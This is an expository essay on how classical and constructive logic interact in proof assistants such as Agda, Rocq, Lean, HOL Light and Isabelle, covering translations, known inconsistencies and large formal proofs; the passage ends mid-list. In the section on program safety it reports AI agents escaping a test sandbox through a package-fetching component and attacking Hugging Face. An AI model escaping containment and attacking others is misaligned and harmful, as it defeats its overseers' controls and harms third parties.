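Friedman (1998), in *classical over intuitionistic*, says that people generally credit the theorem about Peano arithmetic to Gödel, and that his own technique gives a proof "about .01% as difficult". Leivant (1985), in *Syntactic translations and provably recursive functions*, credits Georg Kreisel with the step that removes the double negation.

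*When Agda met Vampire* (Šinkarovs and Rawson, 2026) puts a similar trick to practical use by connecting Agda, a constructive proof assistant, to Vampire, a program that searches for classical proofs automatically. To prove a goal G, Vampire assumes ¬G, meaning "G implies ⊥", and derives ⊥. Šinkarovs and Rawson restrict the assumptions to the form "P₁ and … and Pₙ imply Q", where each part is an atomic statement such as an equation. For these problems, they can replace ⊥ with G throughout the derivation, so "G implies ⊥" becomes "G implies G" and the last line becomes G. In one example, Vampire proves that u = 0 if u + v = v by assuming 0 ≠ u and reaching ⊥ at line 15. After the replacement, line 15 is 0 = u.

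Agda checks the converted proof, so its users don't have to trust Vampire. Šinkarovs and Rawson report that the system automatically proved properties of the complex numbers that had taken an experienced Agda developer about two days to prove. They say that their method is not exactly Friedman's, and it covers only this restricted class of problems.

### Termination claims

A program halts on every input if, for every input n, there is a number m such that the program halts on n within m steps. This is a Π₂ statement, because a computer can check whether the program halts within m steps. So Heyting arithmetic proves termination for exactly the same programs as Peano arithmetic. In Salehi's formulation, the two theories prove the same computable functions to be defined for every input.

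A constructive checker still rejects a termination proof that uses excluded middle. But if the proof is in Peano arithmetic, the two translations turn it into a proof the checker accepts, so requiring constructive proofs doesn't rule out any false termination claims.

We can still find a witness when a Π₂ statement has only a classical proof. Given n, we can try m = 0, 1, 2, ... until F(n, m) = 0, and if the theorem is true, the search will end. The search may take impractically long, and a constructive proof may contain a better method.

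Friedman's argument shows that whenever Heyting arithmetic proves ¬¬E, it also proves E, but it doesn't show that Heyting arithmetic proves the implication "¬¬E implies E". When E has a computable test, that implication is Markov's principle. It implies, for example, that a program halts if it cannot run forever. Constructivists disagree about the principle, and Constable does not think his own arguments establish it.

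### Where the agreement ends

In classical logic, we can prove that every sequence of natural numbers f(0), f(1), f(2), … has a least value. If no value is smaller than f(0), then f(0) is the least. Otherwise, we move to a smaller value and repeat the argument. The value can drop at most f(0) times, so the process must stop.

The argument requires us to know, at each stage, whether a smaller value exists somewhere in the sequence. Take any program, and let f(n) be 1 if the program has not halted within n steps and 0 if it has. We can calculate every term. The least value is 0 if the program halts and 1 if it runs forever, so a general method for finding it would tell us whether any given program halts, and Turing's work rules out such a method.

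Assuming that what Heyting arithmetic proves is true, it does not prove that for every program there is an n at which this sequence takes its least value. Friedman cites as well known that whenever Heyting arithmetic proves "for every n there is an m with property φ", some program computes a suitable m from n. If Heyting arithmetic proved the claim about least values, some program could therefore take a description of any given program and return a position n at which that program's sequence f is least. The given program halts if f(n) is 0 and runs forever if f(n) is 1, so computing f(n) would solve the halting problem, which no program can solve.

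Peano arithmetic does prove the statement. This doesn't conflict with Friedman's theorem, because the statement has the form "for every program there is an n such that for all k, f(n) ≤ f(k)", and the final "for all k" means that no finite calculation can test a proposed n.

Heyting arithmetic proves weaker versions. The Gödel–Gentzen translation gives a proof that there cannot fail to be a least value. A more useful version concerns any method g that, given a position n, names another position g(n) where the value is supposed to be smaller. Heyting arithmetic proves that g fails for some n, meaning that f(n) ≤ f(g(n)). We can find such an n by starting at 0 and applying g repeatedly for as long as the values keep falling, which they can do at most f(0) times.

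The classical proof also needs only a small part of excluded middle, namely that either some value is smaller than this one or none is. Logicians study theories between Heyting and Peano arithmetic that allow excluded middle only for formulas up to some level of complexity. *Prenex normal form theorems in semi-classical arithmetic* (2020) generalises the conservativity result for Π₂ statements to such theories.

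### Constable's reading of classical proofs

Constable objects that Gödel's translation loses too much, because the translated formulas no longer contain "or" and "there exists", the words that express our ability to make decisions and construct objects. He proposes to keep the original formula and hide its evidence instead.

Constable works in the type theory of Nuprl, a constructive proof assistant. For any proposition P, Nuprl has a type, which Constable writes {P}, that has a single element ⋆ if there is evidence for P and is otherwise empty. A proof of P gives a proof of {P}, but the evidence for P can't be recovered from {P}, because {P} supplies only ⋆. Constable adds the axiom that ¬¬P implies {P}. Since ¬¬(P or ¬P) is a constructive theorem, {P or ¬P} follows for every P. We may then argue by cases on P or ¬P, but only while proving another statement in braces. A program can't use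 {P or ¬P} to find out which case holds. For example, {this program halts or it doesn't} holds for every program, but it doesn't provide a way to decide which programs halt.

This approach lets people mix constructive and classical statements in the same theory and tell them apart. It is a weaker defence of classical logic than it may seem, because Constable's axiom makes {P} equivalent to ¬¬P, so a constructivist who accepts only ¬¬P has no new reason to accept P.

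Constable also states that Heyting arithmetic refutes the claim that every program either halts or doesn't. That can't be right if Peano arithmetic is consistent, because Peano arithmetic proves the claim and also proves everything that Heyting arithmetic does. Later in the article he correctly gives a weaker version, that adding the denial of this claim to Heyting arithmetic causes no contradiction. Heyting arithmetic can be extended either to classical arithmetic or to a theory that contradicts classical arithmetic.

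### When consistency is enough for truth

A Π₁ statement has the form "every natural number passes this test", where the test is one a computer can carry out. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain why a theorem of this form is true if the theory that proves it is consistent. Suppose a theory proves "every n passes the test", but some number, say 1,000, fails. Running the test on 1,000 is a finite calculation, which any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can reproduce. The theory therefore also proves that 1,000 fails, so it is inconsistent.

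A constructivist can accept this argument because, for each n, the test either passes or fails, and we can find out which by running it. So a constructivist who believes that a classical theory is consistent should believe its Π₁ theorems, even when their proofs use excluded middle.

Consistency does not guarantee that other theorems are true. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it remains consistent when we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". But the new theory then proves a falsehood, that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. It also proves that a program searching for such a proof will eventually halt, when the program will actually run forever. So before we believe a proof that a program halts, we need to know that the theory is sound, at least for statements of that kind.

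The Riemann Hypothesis, the subject of the 17-million-line Lean proof released in November 2026, does not look like a Π₁ statement, because it concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers. But in 2002 the American mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias published a proof that it is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann Hypothesis is true if and only if, for every n ≥ 1,

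σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ).

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality holds.

The right-hand side is a real number, so a computer can only approximate it. But if the inequality failed for some n, an accurate enough approximation would show it. We can therefore restate the hypothesis as "for all n and k, calculating the right-hand side to k decimal places does not show that σ(n) is larger", which is a Π₁ statement.

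Suppose a consistent theory proves both the Riemann Hypothesis and Lagarias's theorem, which states that the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality holding for every positive integer. Then the theory proves the inequality, so the inequality is true, and by Lagarias's theorem so is the Riemann Hypothesis. This argument doesn't require the theory's axioms about infinite sets to be true. According to Kang and Kim, trusting a theorem checked by Lean requires Lean's type theory to be consistent if the theorem is Π₁, and sound otherwise.

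### Safety claims about programs

Kang and Kim mainly study the claim that a program is safe. They specify what the program must never do, and consider whether running it on input x for s steps produces a violation. A computer can check this for any given x and s. The program is safe if no x and s produce a violation, so the claim that it is safe is a Π₁ statement.

Their example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped through a component for fetching software packages. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but each passed test establishes safety only for one input and one number of steps, and no finite list of tests covers every case.

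A proof can cover every run of a program, usually by induction on the number of steps. The induction uses an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Turing's theorem implies that no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Real computers have finite memory, so one could in principle check every state, but Kang and Kim note that a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, far too many to check one by one.

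Because safety is Π₁, a checked safety proof needs only a consistent theory. A proof that a server eventually answers every request would need more, because it is a claim about termination. In practice, though, inconsistency may be the risk that matters least to a security engineer. Like any checked proof, a safety proof also depends on the checker and on the formal statement. Kang and Kim add that the mathematical model must match the running system, a condition that proofs in pure mathematics don't have to meet. They argue that this condition failed in July. OpenAI's tests treated the package component only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also use it to send their own requests. A valid safety proof based on that model of the component would not have stopped them.

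Kang and Kim acknowledge that their note rests on known results. They contribute a framework that covers both security and mathematics.

### Beyond arithmetic

Both translations work for any theory that can prove the translations of its own axioms. Selinger emphasises that Friedman's argument applies to any such theory, and Leivant describes large classes of suitable axioms by their form.

Friedman applied the method to several much stronger theories. One is second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of natural numbers to Peano arithmetic. Another, which he calls type theory, also has sets of such sets, and so on through all finite levels. In each case the classical and constructive versions prove the same Π₂ statements. He also showed that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of classical mathematics, and a constructive formulation of it prove termination for the same programs.

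Friedman's result does not automatically apply to the type theories behind Agda, Rocq and Lean, because his "type theory" is not the kind in which propositions are types and proofs are programs. To get a similar guarantee for one of these theories, someone has to show that the translations work for all of that theory's rules and axioms.

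## Agda in 2010: a checker that excluded middle made inconsistent

Adding excluded middle to constructive arithmetic cannot create a contradiction, but adding it to Agda once did. In January 2010 the computer scientist Chung-Kil Hur sent about 60 lines of code to the Agda mailing list. Hur (2010), *Agda with the excluded middle is inconsistent*, assumes excluded middle and derives ⊥. Agda accepted the code, and it applied its own rules correctly in doing so. One of those rules contradicts classical mathematics, though most users would not have thought of it as an axiom.

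### Injective type constructors

A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. A type constructor is a function that returns a type. For example, List takes the type of numbers and returns the type of lists of numbers. Agda treated every type constructor for data types as injective, so a proof that List A = List B yielded a proof that A = B. This assumption helps the type checker work out details the user leaves out. Thorsten Altenkirch, replying to Hur in January 2010, suspected that the idea came from Haskell, whose type checker makes the same assumption.

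The rule is harmless for List, but Hur applied it to a constructor whose input is itself a function. In Agda, Set is the type of ordinary types, and Set → Set is the type of functions from types to types, such as List. Hur declared:

```
data I : (Set -> Set) -> Set where
```

This gives a type I(F) for every function F from types to types. Nothing follows "where", so none of these types has any elements. By Agda's rule, I(F) = I(G) only if F = G, so each function in Set → Set has its own type in Set. But Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows that there are more sets of whole numbers than whole numbers, also shows that there are more functions from types to types than types, so there should not be enough types to give each function a different one.

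### The counting argument

Hur derives a contradiction from this in four steps. The type Empty has no elements, and the type One has exactly one.

1. Define a function J that reads the labels. Given a type a, let J(a) be F if a = I(F) for some F. If there is no such F, let J(a) be the function that sends every type to Empty. Excluded middle guarantees that one of the two cases holds.
2. Show that J reaches every function from types to types. Given F, let a = I(F). Then J(a) is some G with I(G) = I(F), and injectivity gives G = F.
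3. Define a diagonal function D. Let D(a) be One if J(a)(a) = Empty, and let it be Empty otherwise. This uses excluded middle again.
4. By step 2, D = J(a) for some a, so D(a) = J(a)(a). If J(a)(a) = Empty, then D(a) = One, which would make One equal to Empty. If J(a)(a) is not Empty, then D(a) = Empty, so J(a)(a) is Empty after all.

Hugo Herbelin found a shorter version the next day that essentially uses excluded middle only once, to decide whether a type has the form I(F). His diagonal function D sends I(F) to the negation of F(I(F)), and every other type to One. D(I(D)) is therefore a proposition that equals its own negation.

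Without excluded middle, the proof fails at step 1. Dan Doel pointed out in the same discussion that Agda has no operation for checking whether a type is I(F) for some F, so nobody can write J as a program. He also argued that the labels need not run out. Every type and function definable in Agda has a finite program text, so there are no more functions than types when viewed from outside Agda.

Constructively, then, Hur had proved it false that every type either has an element or can be shown to have none. One can refute this general principle without being able to refute any single case of it, as described in the Metamath library's warning about excluded middle. Noam Zeilberger made this point when another participant took Hur's result to mean that Agda was inconsistent even without excluded middle. Still, nobody knew that Agda was consistent, and Nils Anders Danielsson, one of its developers,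 suspected that another proof of ⊥ would not be too hard to find.

Injectivity leads to a contradiction even in constructive logic if the theory also has an impredicative type of propositions, where a proposition may be defined by quantifying over all propositions, including itself. Hur credits the argument to Alexandre Miquel. Now let I assign a proposition to each function from propositions to propositions, and let R(x) mean that F(x) is false for every F with x = I(F). By injectivity, R(I(F)) holds exactly when F(I(F)) is false. If F is R, then R(I(R)) holds exactly when it is false. Coq allows the definition of R but has no rule that makes I injective, while Agda had the injectivity rule but does not allow the definition. Thierry Coquand noticed that Bertrand Russell discusses a similar contradiction in an appendix to *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903).

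### What Agda changed

Danielsson tried removing the rule and reported that he had to modify only two functions in the 168 files of Agda's standard library. On 8 January, the day after Hur's message, Ulf Norell made injectivity an option that users have to switch on. Without it, Agda rejects Hur's proof. The change reached users in version 2.2.8 that September. Danielsson's release announcement describes the option as "anti-classical and possibly inconsistent". Agda's safe mode does not allow the option, and the current manual cites Hur's construction as the reason. Other systems also assumed injectivity. In 2015 David Christiansen ported Hur's proof to one of them, Idris, another programming language with dependent types.

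Zeilberger, writing in the same thread, did not think Agda had to change. He doubted that a constructive type theory should have to accommodate classical mathematics, and thought users who wanted to reason classically could do so without adding excluded middle.

Altenkirch accepted that a constructive theory might have good reasons to contradict excluded middle, but he saw none here. All the types I(F) are empty, so I is really a constant function, and a constant function is not injective. He called the rule an instance of something "wrong but not wrong enough to make the theory inconsistent". Doel's intuition was that I(F) and I(G) remain distinct expressions because Agda cannot simplify one to the other. That explains why the rule may be consistent, but it is a weak reason to give up classical mathematics, especially since the library needed only two small repairs to work without the rule.

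### Excluded middle and an impredicative Set in Coq

Coq had run into a similar conflict several years earlier. It separates propositions, which belong to the type Prop, from data such as numbers and lists, which belong to Set. Ordinary excluded middle is a statement in Prop. Proofs can argue by cases on it, but a program that returns data cannot use it to choose what to return. A stronger form, written {A}+{¬A}, allows programs to make that choice.

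At the time Set was also impredicative, so a data type could quantify over all data types, including itself. In April 2001 Geuvers announced in *Classical Logic and Coq* that assuming {A}+{¬A} for every proposition A leads to a contradiction in Coq. He adapted Tonny Hurkens's proof of Girard's paradox, a contradiction in type theories that place too few restrictions on quantifying over types. A reply signed Gerard preferred to call the result an internal proof that the logic is undecidable, but agreed that Coq's users needed a warning. Both descriptions seem right, because one could prove in Coq that no function decides every proposition, so anyone who assumed such a function could prove anything.

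Rocq's *Library Coq.Logic.Berardi* helps explain why excluded middle is consistent in Prop but not in an impredicative Set. In Prop, excluded middle implies that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. The proof uses a diagonal argument to construct a "truth value" that equals its own negation, which can happen only if the two truth values coincide. Classical mathematicians can accept this, but a similar collapse in Set would make the data values true and false equal, contradicting a proof in Coq that they differ.

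Even if classical mathematicians never assume directly that programs can decide propositions, the assumption follows from principles they accept. Chicli, Pottier and Simpson (2002), in *Mathematical Quotients and Quotient Types in Coq*, derived it from ordinary excluded middle and unique choice, which mathematicians use constantly. Unique choice is the principle that if every x is related to exactly one y, then some function takes each x to its y.

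By excluded middle, for every proposition P there is exactly one value b, true or false, such that b is true if and only if P holds. Unique choice then gives a function that takes each P to its b, and this function decides every proposition. As Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Logic.ClassicalUniqueChoice* explains, unique choice makes such a function available only inside proofs, so the result is the double negation of the stronger form of excluded middle. This contradicts the negation of the stronger form, which Geuvers had proved.

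The contradiction arises only when ordinary excluded middle, unique choice and an impredicative Set are combined. In 2004 the developers of Coq made Set predicative by default in version 8.0, so excluded middle and unique choice can be added safely. An option still makes Set impredicative. Benjamin Werner noted in the 2010 discussion that Coq with this option proves that excluded middle fails for Set. He did not regard that as an inconsistency, but found it uncomfortable for a proof system.

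### Propositional extensionality and Coq's termination check

At the end of 2013, Coq's users found that they could disprove propositional extensionality in Coq. This principle, which says that if P and Q imply each other, then P = Q, seems even safer to assume than excluded middle. It is obviously true if a proposition is just a truth value, and Lean includes it among its standard axioms.

The reason lay in how Coq checks that programs terminate. To keep out programs that call themselves forever, Coq accepts a recursive function only if each call receives a smaller part of the original input. In January 2014 Dénès, in *newbie questions about homotopy theory*, gave a short version of the problem for Agda. Suppose that:

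- Box is a type whose elements have the form wrap(x), where x is a function from Empty to Box;
- loop is a function from Box to Empty, defined by loop(wrap(x)) = loop(x).

Box has an element, because there is a function from Empty to any type. So loop would produce an element of Empty, which is a contradiction.

The checker normally rejects loop, because x is a function from Empty to Box, not an element of Box. But if Box is a proposition, then "Box" and "Empty implies Box" are both true, so propositional extensionality makes them equal and lets us treat x as an element of Box. The termination check also passes, because x is a part of wrap(x), but nothing guarantees that the element of Box we get from x is smaller than wrap(x).

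Dénès traced the fault to Coq's definition of "smaller part", which was slightly wrong for programs whose types depend on data. He already had a patch, but found it harder to exclude the bad definitions without also excluding useful ones. In March 2014 he posted a similar paradox for infinite data structures, where a different check applies, and Andreas Abel translated it into Agda. Dénès thought this suggested "more than just an implementation bug". Coq 8.5, released in 2016, has a stricter check that makes propositional extensionality compatible with Coq again.

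### Excluded middle and univalence

Univalence, an axiom that the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky proposed in the late 2000s, extends this idea from propositions to types. Roughly, under this axiom any one-to-one correspondence between two types gives a proof that they are equal, and using this proof to move an element from one type to the other produces the corresponding element.

The univalence axiom conflicts with excluded middle if excluded middle covers all types. Unrestricted excluded middle would supply a function that, for every type A, returns either an element of A or a proof that A is empty. Let Bool be the type with elements true and false. Bool is not empty, so for Bool the function returns an element b. Swapping true and false is a one-to-one correspondence between Bool and itself, so univalence gives a proof that Bool = Bool. Functions in type theory respect equality, so moving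 b along this proof must give b back. But it gives the other element, because the proof was built from the swap.

The argument fails for types with at most one element, because there is nothing to swap. In the type theory that Voevodsky and others built around univalence, only these types count as propositions. Excluded middle restricted to them is compatible with univalence, because Voevodsky's model, which he constructed inside classical set theory, satisfies both. A classical mathematician loses little by the restriction, because excluded middle still covers every proposition. The unrestricted version also picks an element from every non-empty type, which makes it a strong form of the axiom of choice.

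Univalence also conflicts with the principle K, that the only proof that something equals itself is the trivial one. Under univalence, swapping true and false gives a second proof that Bool = Bool. Agda's safe mode therefore does not allow K together with the option that makes univalence provable. Univalence can also interfere with running programs, even where it causes no contradiction. Homotopy Type Theory's *Univalence versus Extraction* (2012) considers Coq's extraction, which turns proofs into ordinary programs and discards the parts in Prop, including proofs of equality. If one of those proofs swaps true and false, the program needs it to compute the right answer.

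### Axioms that classical logic refutes

Some constructivists deliberately adopt axioms that contradict excluded middle. One is Church's thesis, which, in the form logicians add to Heyting arithmetic, states that if for every n there is an m with some property, then a program computes such an m from n. Friedman cited a similar-sounding fact about Heyting arithmetic's theorems, but Church's thesis is an axiom inside the theory.

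Suppose that every program either halts or does not. Then for every program n there is a number m that is 0 if n halts and 1 if it does not. By Church's thesis, some program computes m from n. That program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Heyting arithmetic with Church's thesis therefore refutes the supposition, which Peano arithmetic proves.

Both theories are consistent if Heyting arithmetic is. The Gödel–Gentzen translation shows this for Peano arithmetic. For the theory with Church's thesis, it follows from an interpretation that the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1945, in which programs serve as evidence for statements. So two proof checkers without bugs can certify theorems that contradict each other.

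Brouwer's continuity principle also refutes the general principle of excluded middle, as does his claim about functions on the real numbers. One version says that a function which takes an infinite sequence of numbers and returns a number can depend on only finitely many terms of the sequence. This is plausible if functions are programs, which must return a result in finite time. Excluded middle would let us define a function that returns 0 for the all-zero sequence and 1 for every other, but no finite number of terms could determine the function's value for the all-zero sequence. Altenkirch thought the continuity principle was a better reason than injectivity for contradicting excluded middle.

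Doel mentions a stranger theorem, that the natural numbers can be paired one to one with the functions that take an infinite sequence of bits and return a single bit. This theorem also needs another axiom or two. Classically, there are too many of these functions for such a pairing. But if each function reads only a fixed number of bits, a finite table describes it completely, and we can number the tables.

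If the two sides mean different things by "or", they do not conflict in principle. This does not help someone who copies a theorem from one checker's library into another's, because the formal statements may look identical. Π₁ statements are less of a problem, because a Π₁ statement proved in a checker is true as long as the checker's logic is consistent.

### An axiom's safety depends on the theory

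Excluded middle and the continuity principle are each compatible with basic constructive type theory, but not with each other. Whether excluded middle is safe therefore depends on the rest of the theory, including the rules that the checker applies without listing them as axioms. In Hur's proof, excluded middle is the only declared axiom. A classical mathematician checking the list of axioms would have found nothing objectionable, because injectivity was built into how Agda compared types. Coq's termination check and its impredicative Set were also built in.

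Stating excluded middle as a hypothesis would not have helped either. In Agda as of January 2010, "excluded middle implies S" was provable for every statement S, so a checked theorem of that form gave no evidence for S.

The usual way to rule out such conflicts is to give a model, an interpretation that makes all the rules and axioms true together. Altenkirch asked for something close to this: he wanted new principles justified by a semantic explanation or by a translation into a type theory that people already understand. But a model covers only the rules its author considered. If developers later add a rule for comparing types or loosen the termination check, someone has to extend the model to cover the change.

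## The odd order theorem in Rocq and the Kepler conjecture in HOL Light

People have checked very long proofs in both constructive and classical systems. In 2012, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished checking the odd order theorem in Coq (now Rocq) without adding excluded middle or any other axiom. In 2014, a team led by Thomas Hales finished checking the Kepler conjecture, mostly in HOL Light, whose built-in logic is classical. Neither team set out to settle anything about excluded middle. Gonthier's team did not initially aim for a constructive proof, and HOL Light suited Hales's team largely because of its library of real analysis.

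### The odd order theorem

The odd order theorem states that every finite group of odd order is solvable. A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity element and an inverse for every element, such as the symmetries of a square. Its order is the number of its elements. A finite group is solvable if it breaks down in stages into pieces in which ab = ba for all elements a and b. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved the theorem in 1963, in a paper that filled an issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*.

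The formal proof took six years. Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues report in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* that it has more than 150,000 lines, including about 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems. The roughly 250 pages of mathematics in the two books they followed became 40,000 lines, and most of the rest develop background theory. The team also wrote a short file that states the theorem from scratch, without the library's notation, so that readers can check the statement. The current release, Rocq Prover's *coq-mathcomp-odd-order* (2025), still includes that file.

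The textbook proof takes a smallest counterexample G and derives a contradiction. A constructive proof cannot assume in general that a smallest counterexample exists, because the principle that every non-empty set of numbers has a least member implies excluded middle. It can instead use induction on the order of the group. If all smaller groups of odd order are solvable, the textbook argument derives a contradiction from the assumption that G is not. This proves ¬¬(G is solvable), and the double negation can be removed because solvability is decidable for finite groups. A group with n elements has only 2ⁿ subsets, so a program could search them all for a suitable chain of subgroups. The proof does not require running this program, which would be far too slow for large groups.

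Where possible, Gonthier's library represents a property as a function that returns true or false, a technique called boolean reflection. A proof can then argue by cases on the property, because every boolean is either true or false.

The second half of the textbook proof uses characters, which are functions from a group to the complex numbers. No program can decide whether two arbitrary complex numbers are equal. But the values of characters are always algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with integer coefficients), and equality of these is decidable. The team therefore constructed the algebraic numbers and used them in place of the complex numbers.

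### Working under a double negation

Some results about representing groups by matrices still had no constructive proof, because they require decisions that no program can make over fields such as the rational numbers. For these, Gonthier and colleagues proved the double negation, which they wrote in an unusual form:

classically P: for every boolean b, if P implies b, then b.

Here b, used as a statement, means "b is true". If we choose b to be false, the definition gives ¬¬P. Conversely, suppose that ¬¬P holds and that P implies b. If b were false, P would be false too, contradicting ¬¬P. So b is true.

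Given "classically P", we can assume P while proving any boolean statement b, because the definition reduces the goal to proving that P implies b. Only one file uses the operator, and the double negations disappear before the end of the proof because the library also treats solvability as a boolean. The odd order theorem itself therefore needs no weakening.

Avoiding axioms made the theorem only slightly more certain. The theorem is a Π₁ statement, since it says that every finite multiplication table for a group of odd order passes a computable test. So a proof using excluded middle would have been just as convincing to anyone who believes that Coq with excluded middle is consistent. The constructive proof doesn't depend on that belief, and Agda's history is a reason not to assume that every type theory is consistent with excluded middle.

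### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998 with the help of long computer calculations. The referees became strongly convinced that the approach was right, but they could not certify every step, and the full proof did not appear until 2006. In January 2003 Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to check the proof formally.

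Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, describe the result. They take balls of radius 1 and identify a packing with the set V of their centres, so that any two points of V are at least 2 apart. The formal statement is that for every packing V there is a real number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the open ball of radius r around the origin contains at most

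πr³/√18 + cr²

points of V. The second term allows for irregularities near the boundary, which matter less and less as r grows.

HOL Light's kernel, a few hundred lines long, implements a logic with ten rules and three axioms. One axiom provides an infinite set, another states that functions with the same outputs are equal, and the third is the axiom of choice. Excluded middle follows from the other principles by an argument that Radu Diaconescu published in 1975, so it doesn't need its own axiom.

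Besides ordinary mathematical reasoning, the proof needs three large calculations:

- **Nonlinear inequalities.** The proof depends on hundreds of inequalities in up to six variables, which the team split into more than 23,000. To show that a function is negative on a box, HOL Light calculates an upper bound that holds for the whole box, and if the bound is not good enough, it cuts the box into smaller ones. It derives even the arithmetic by the rules of logic, so this took about 5,000 processor-hours. A second run on other machines gave identical results.
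- **Linear programs.** The proof also has to show that 43,078 systems of linear inequalities have no solution. An outside program finds multipliers with which the inequalities add up to an absurdity, such as 0 ≤ −0.2974. HOL Light only has to check the sum, and all the systems together take about 15 hours.
- **Graphs.** Any counterexample would give rise to a planar graph of a restricted kind. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formalised the search for these graphs in Isabelle, and Nipkow completed the proof that the search misses none. The final list has 18,762 graphs.

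For the graphs, Isabelle turns functions defined in its logic into an ordinary program, runs it through about two billion graphs, and accepts the answer as a theorem. HOL Light's kernel does not allow this, so the team translated the statement of the Isabelle theorem into HOL Light by hand and assumed it there. Hales and colleagues consider this translation their "single greatest vulnerability to error", although it required no mathematical reasoning. They also modified HOL Light to combine inequalities proved in separate sessions, by comparing digital fingerprints of the theorems and of everything in their definitions.

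The trusted base of the full result is therefore much larger than HOL Light's kernel, and it nearly included Coq as well. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes a plan for Coq to check the nonlinear inequalities, though the ultimate aim was to use one proof assistant for everything.

### What a constructive proof of Kepler would need

Much of the Kepler proof would work without excluded middle. The conclusion is that a number does not exceed a certain bound. This is a negation, so deriving a contradiction from a counterexample proves it constructively. The linear programs often split on whether a real number x satisfies x ≤ a or a ≤ x, which no algorithm can decide for every x. But the double negation of each split is a constructive theorem, so we may assume the split while deriving a contradiction, as Gonthier's team did with its booleans.

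Compactness would cause more trouble. Classically, a continuous function on a closed and bounded region has a maximum at some point, and the Kepler proof uses compactness to replace an arbitrary counterexample with one of a special form. Constructively, we can calculate the maximum as accurately as we like, but we may not be able to find a point where the function reaches it. A constructive proof would probably have to work with packings that are nearly the worst possible, and keep track of the errors. That would be awkward for the few nonlinear inequalities that are sharp, because they leave no room for error.

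Even the statement would need care, because counting the points of V in an open ball requires knowing which points lie inside it, and this is undecidable for points close to the boundary. We could say instead that no list of distinct points in the ball is longer than the bound. The number c is less of a problem, because Hales and colleagues say that one small, computable c works for every packing. They did not formalise this stronger claim.

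With a fixed c, the conjecture would be a Π₁ statement. A counterexample would be a rational number r and a whole number N, greater than the bound, such that N points fit in the ball. Alfred Tarski's decision procedure for the algebra of real numbers can determine whether N points fit, and decimal approximations can handle π. So if HOL Light proved that version, the consistency of HOL Light would be enough to guarantee that the version is true, whatever one thinks of the classical steps.

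### A program from a proof

Program extraction keeps the algorithm in a constructive existence proof and discards the parts that only show that its answer is correct.

Take division with remainder. For all natural numbers a and b, there are numbers q and r such that a = (b + 1)q + r and r ≤ b. (Dividing by b + 1 avoids division by zero.) The proof is by induction on a:

- If a = 0, take q = 0 and r = 0.
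- Suppose that a = (b + 1)q + r with r ≤ b. If r = b, then a + 1 = (b + 1)(q + 1), so the new quotient is q + 1 and the new remainder is 0. If r ≠ b, keep q and increase the remainder to r + 1, which is still at most b.

Berghofer (2025), in *Examples for program extraction in Higher-Order Logic*, extracts a program from a proof of this theorem. In Haskell it would be:

```
divide b 0 = (0, 0)
divide b a =
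  let (r, q) = divide b (a - 1)
  in if r == b then (0, q + 1) else (r + 1, q)
```

The induction has become a program that calls itself, and the case split has become an `if`. To divide 7 by 3, we set b = 2. The pairs (r, q) for a = 0 to 7 are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), so the remainder is 1 and the quotient is 2.

A different proof gives a different program. The division proof in Rocq's library repeatedly subtracts the divisor, and in the Rocq Prover manual's example, the extracted program divides 173 by 15 and returns the quotient 11 and the remainder 8. The choice of proof can greatly affect the program's running time. Berghofer gives two proofs that if more objects than boxes are put into the boxes, some box gets at least two. The program extracted from the first proof takes polynomial time, but the one from the second, which he calls "quite elegant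 from a mathematical point of view", takes exponential time.

Extracting a program from the division proof requires a way to decide whether r = b. Berghofer first proves that any two natural numbers are equal or different, and this proof becomes the program's equality test. If we cited excluded middle for r = b instead, the program's `if` would have no test to run. The usual textbook proof, which takes the least natural number of the form a − (b + 1)q, has a similar problem. If it relies on the general principle that every nonempty set of natural numbers has a least member, it gives no method for finding that member, though a search through the finitely many candidates would work. A proof by contradiction does not supply the quotient and remainder either.

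In Rocq, extraction discards proofs in Prop, so classical reasoning does no harm there. We could use excluded middle to show that r ≤ b and still get the same program. But according to the manual, if an axiom has to supply data and the user provides no code for it, the extracted program contains an exception labelled "AXIOM TO BE REALIZED". The manual also warns that an inconsistent axiom can lead to wrong answers or endless loops even if extraction discards it.

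Berghofer's example comes from Isabelle/HOL, the version of Isabelle for classical higher-order logic. So a classical checker can support program extraction, provided that the user writes the relevant proof constructively. Isabelle also returns a theorem that the extracted program is correct. Extraction in a constructive checker may still not produce an interesting program. The odd order theorem would yield very little, because its conclusion is a boolean that is always true.

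### A circular definition in Isabelle/HOL

Isabelle/HOL's logic is close to HOL Light's, but it adds overloading, which lets one name have separate definitions for different types. The sign +, for example, can mean addition of numbers or of polynomials. A definition ought to be harmless, since it only introduces an abbreviation that one could always expand. But Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, show that versions before Isabelle2016 accepted these three declarations:

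1. There is a constant c, which may have a different value in each type.
2. T is a type whose elements are True and the truth value c.
3. The truth value c is defined as "T does not have exactly one element".

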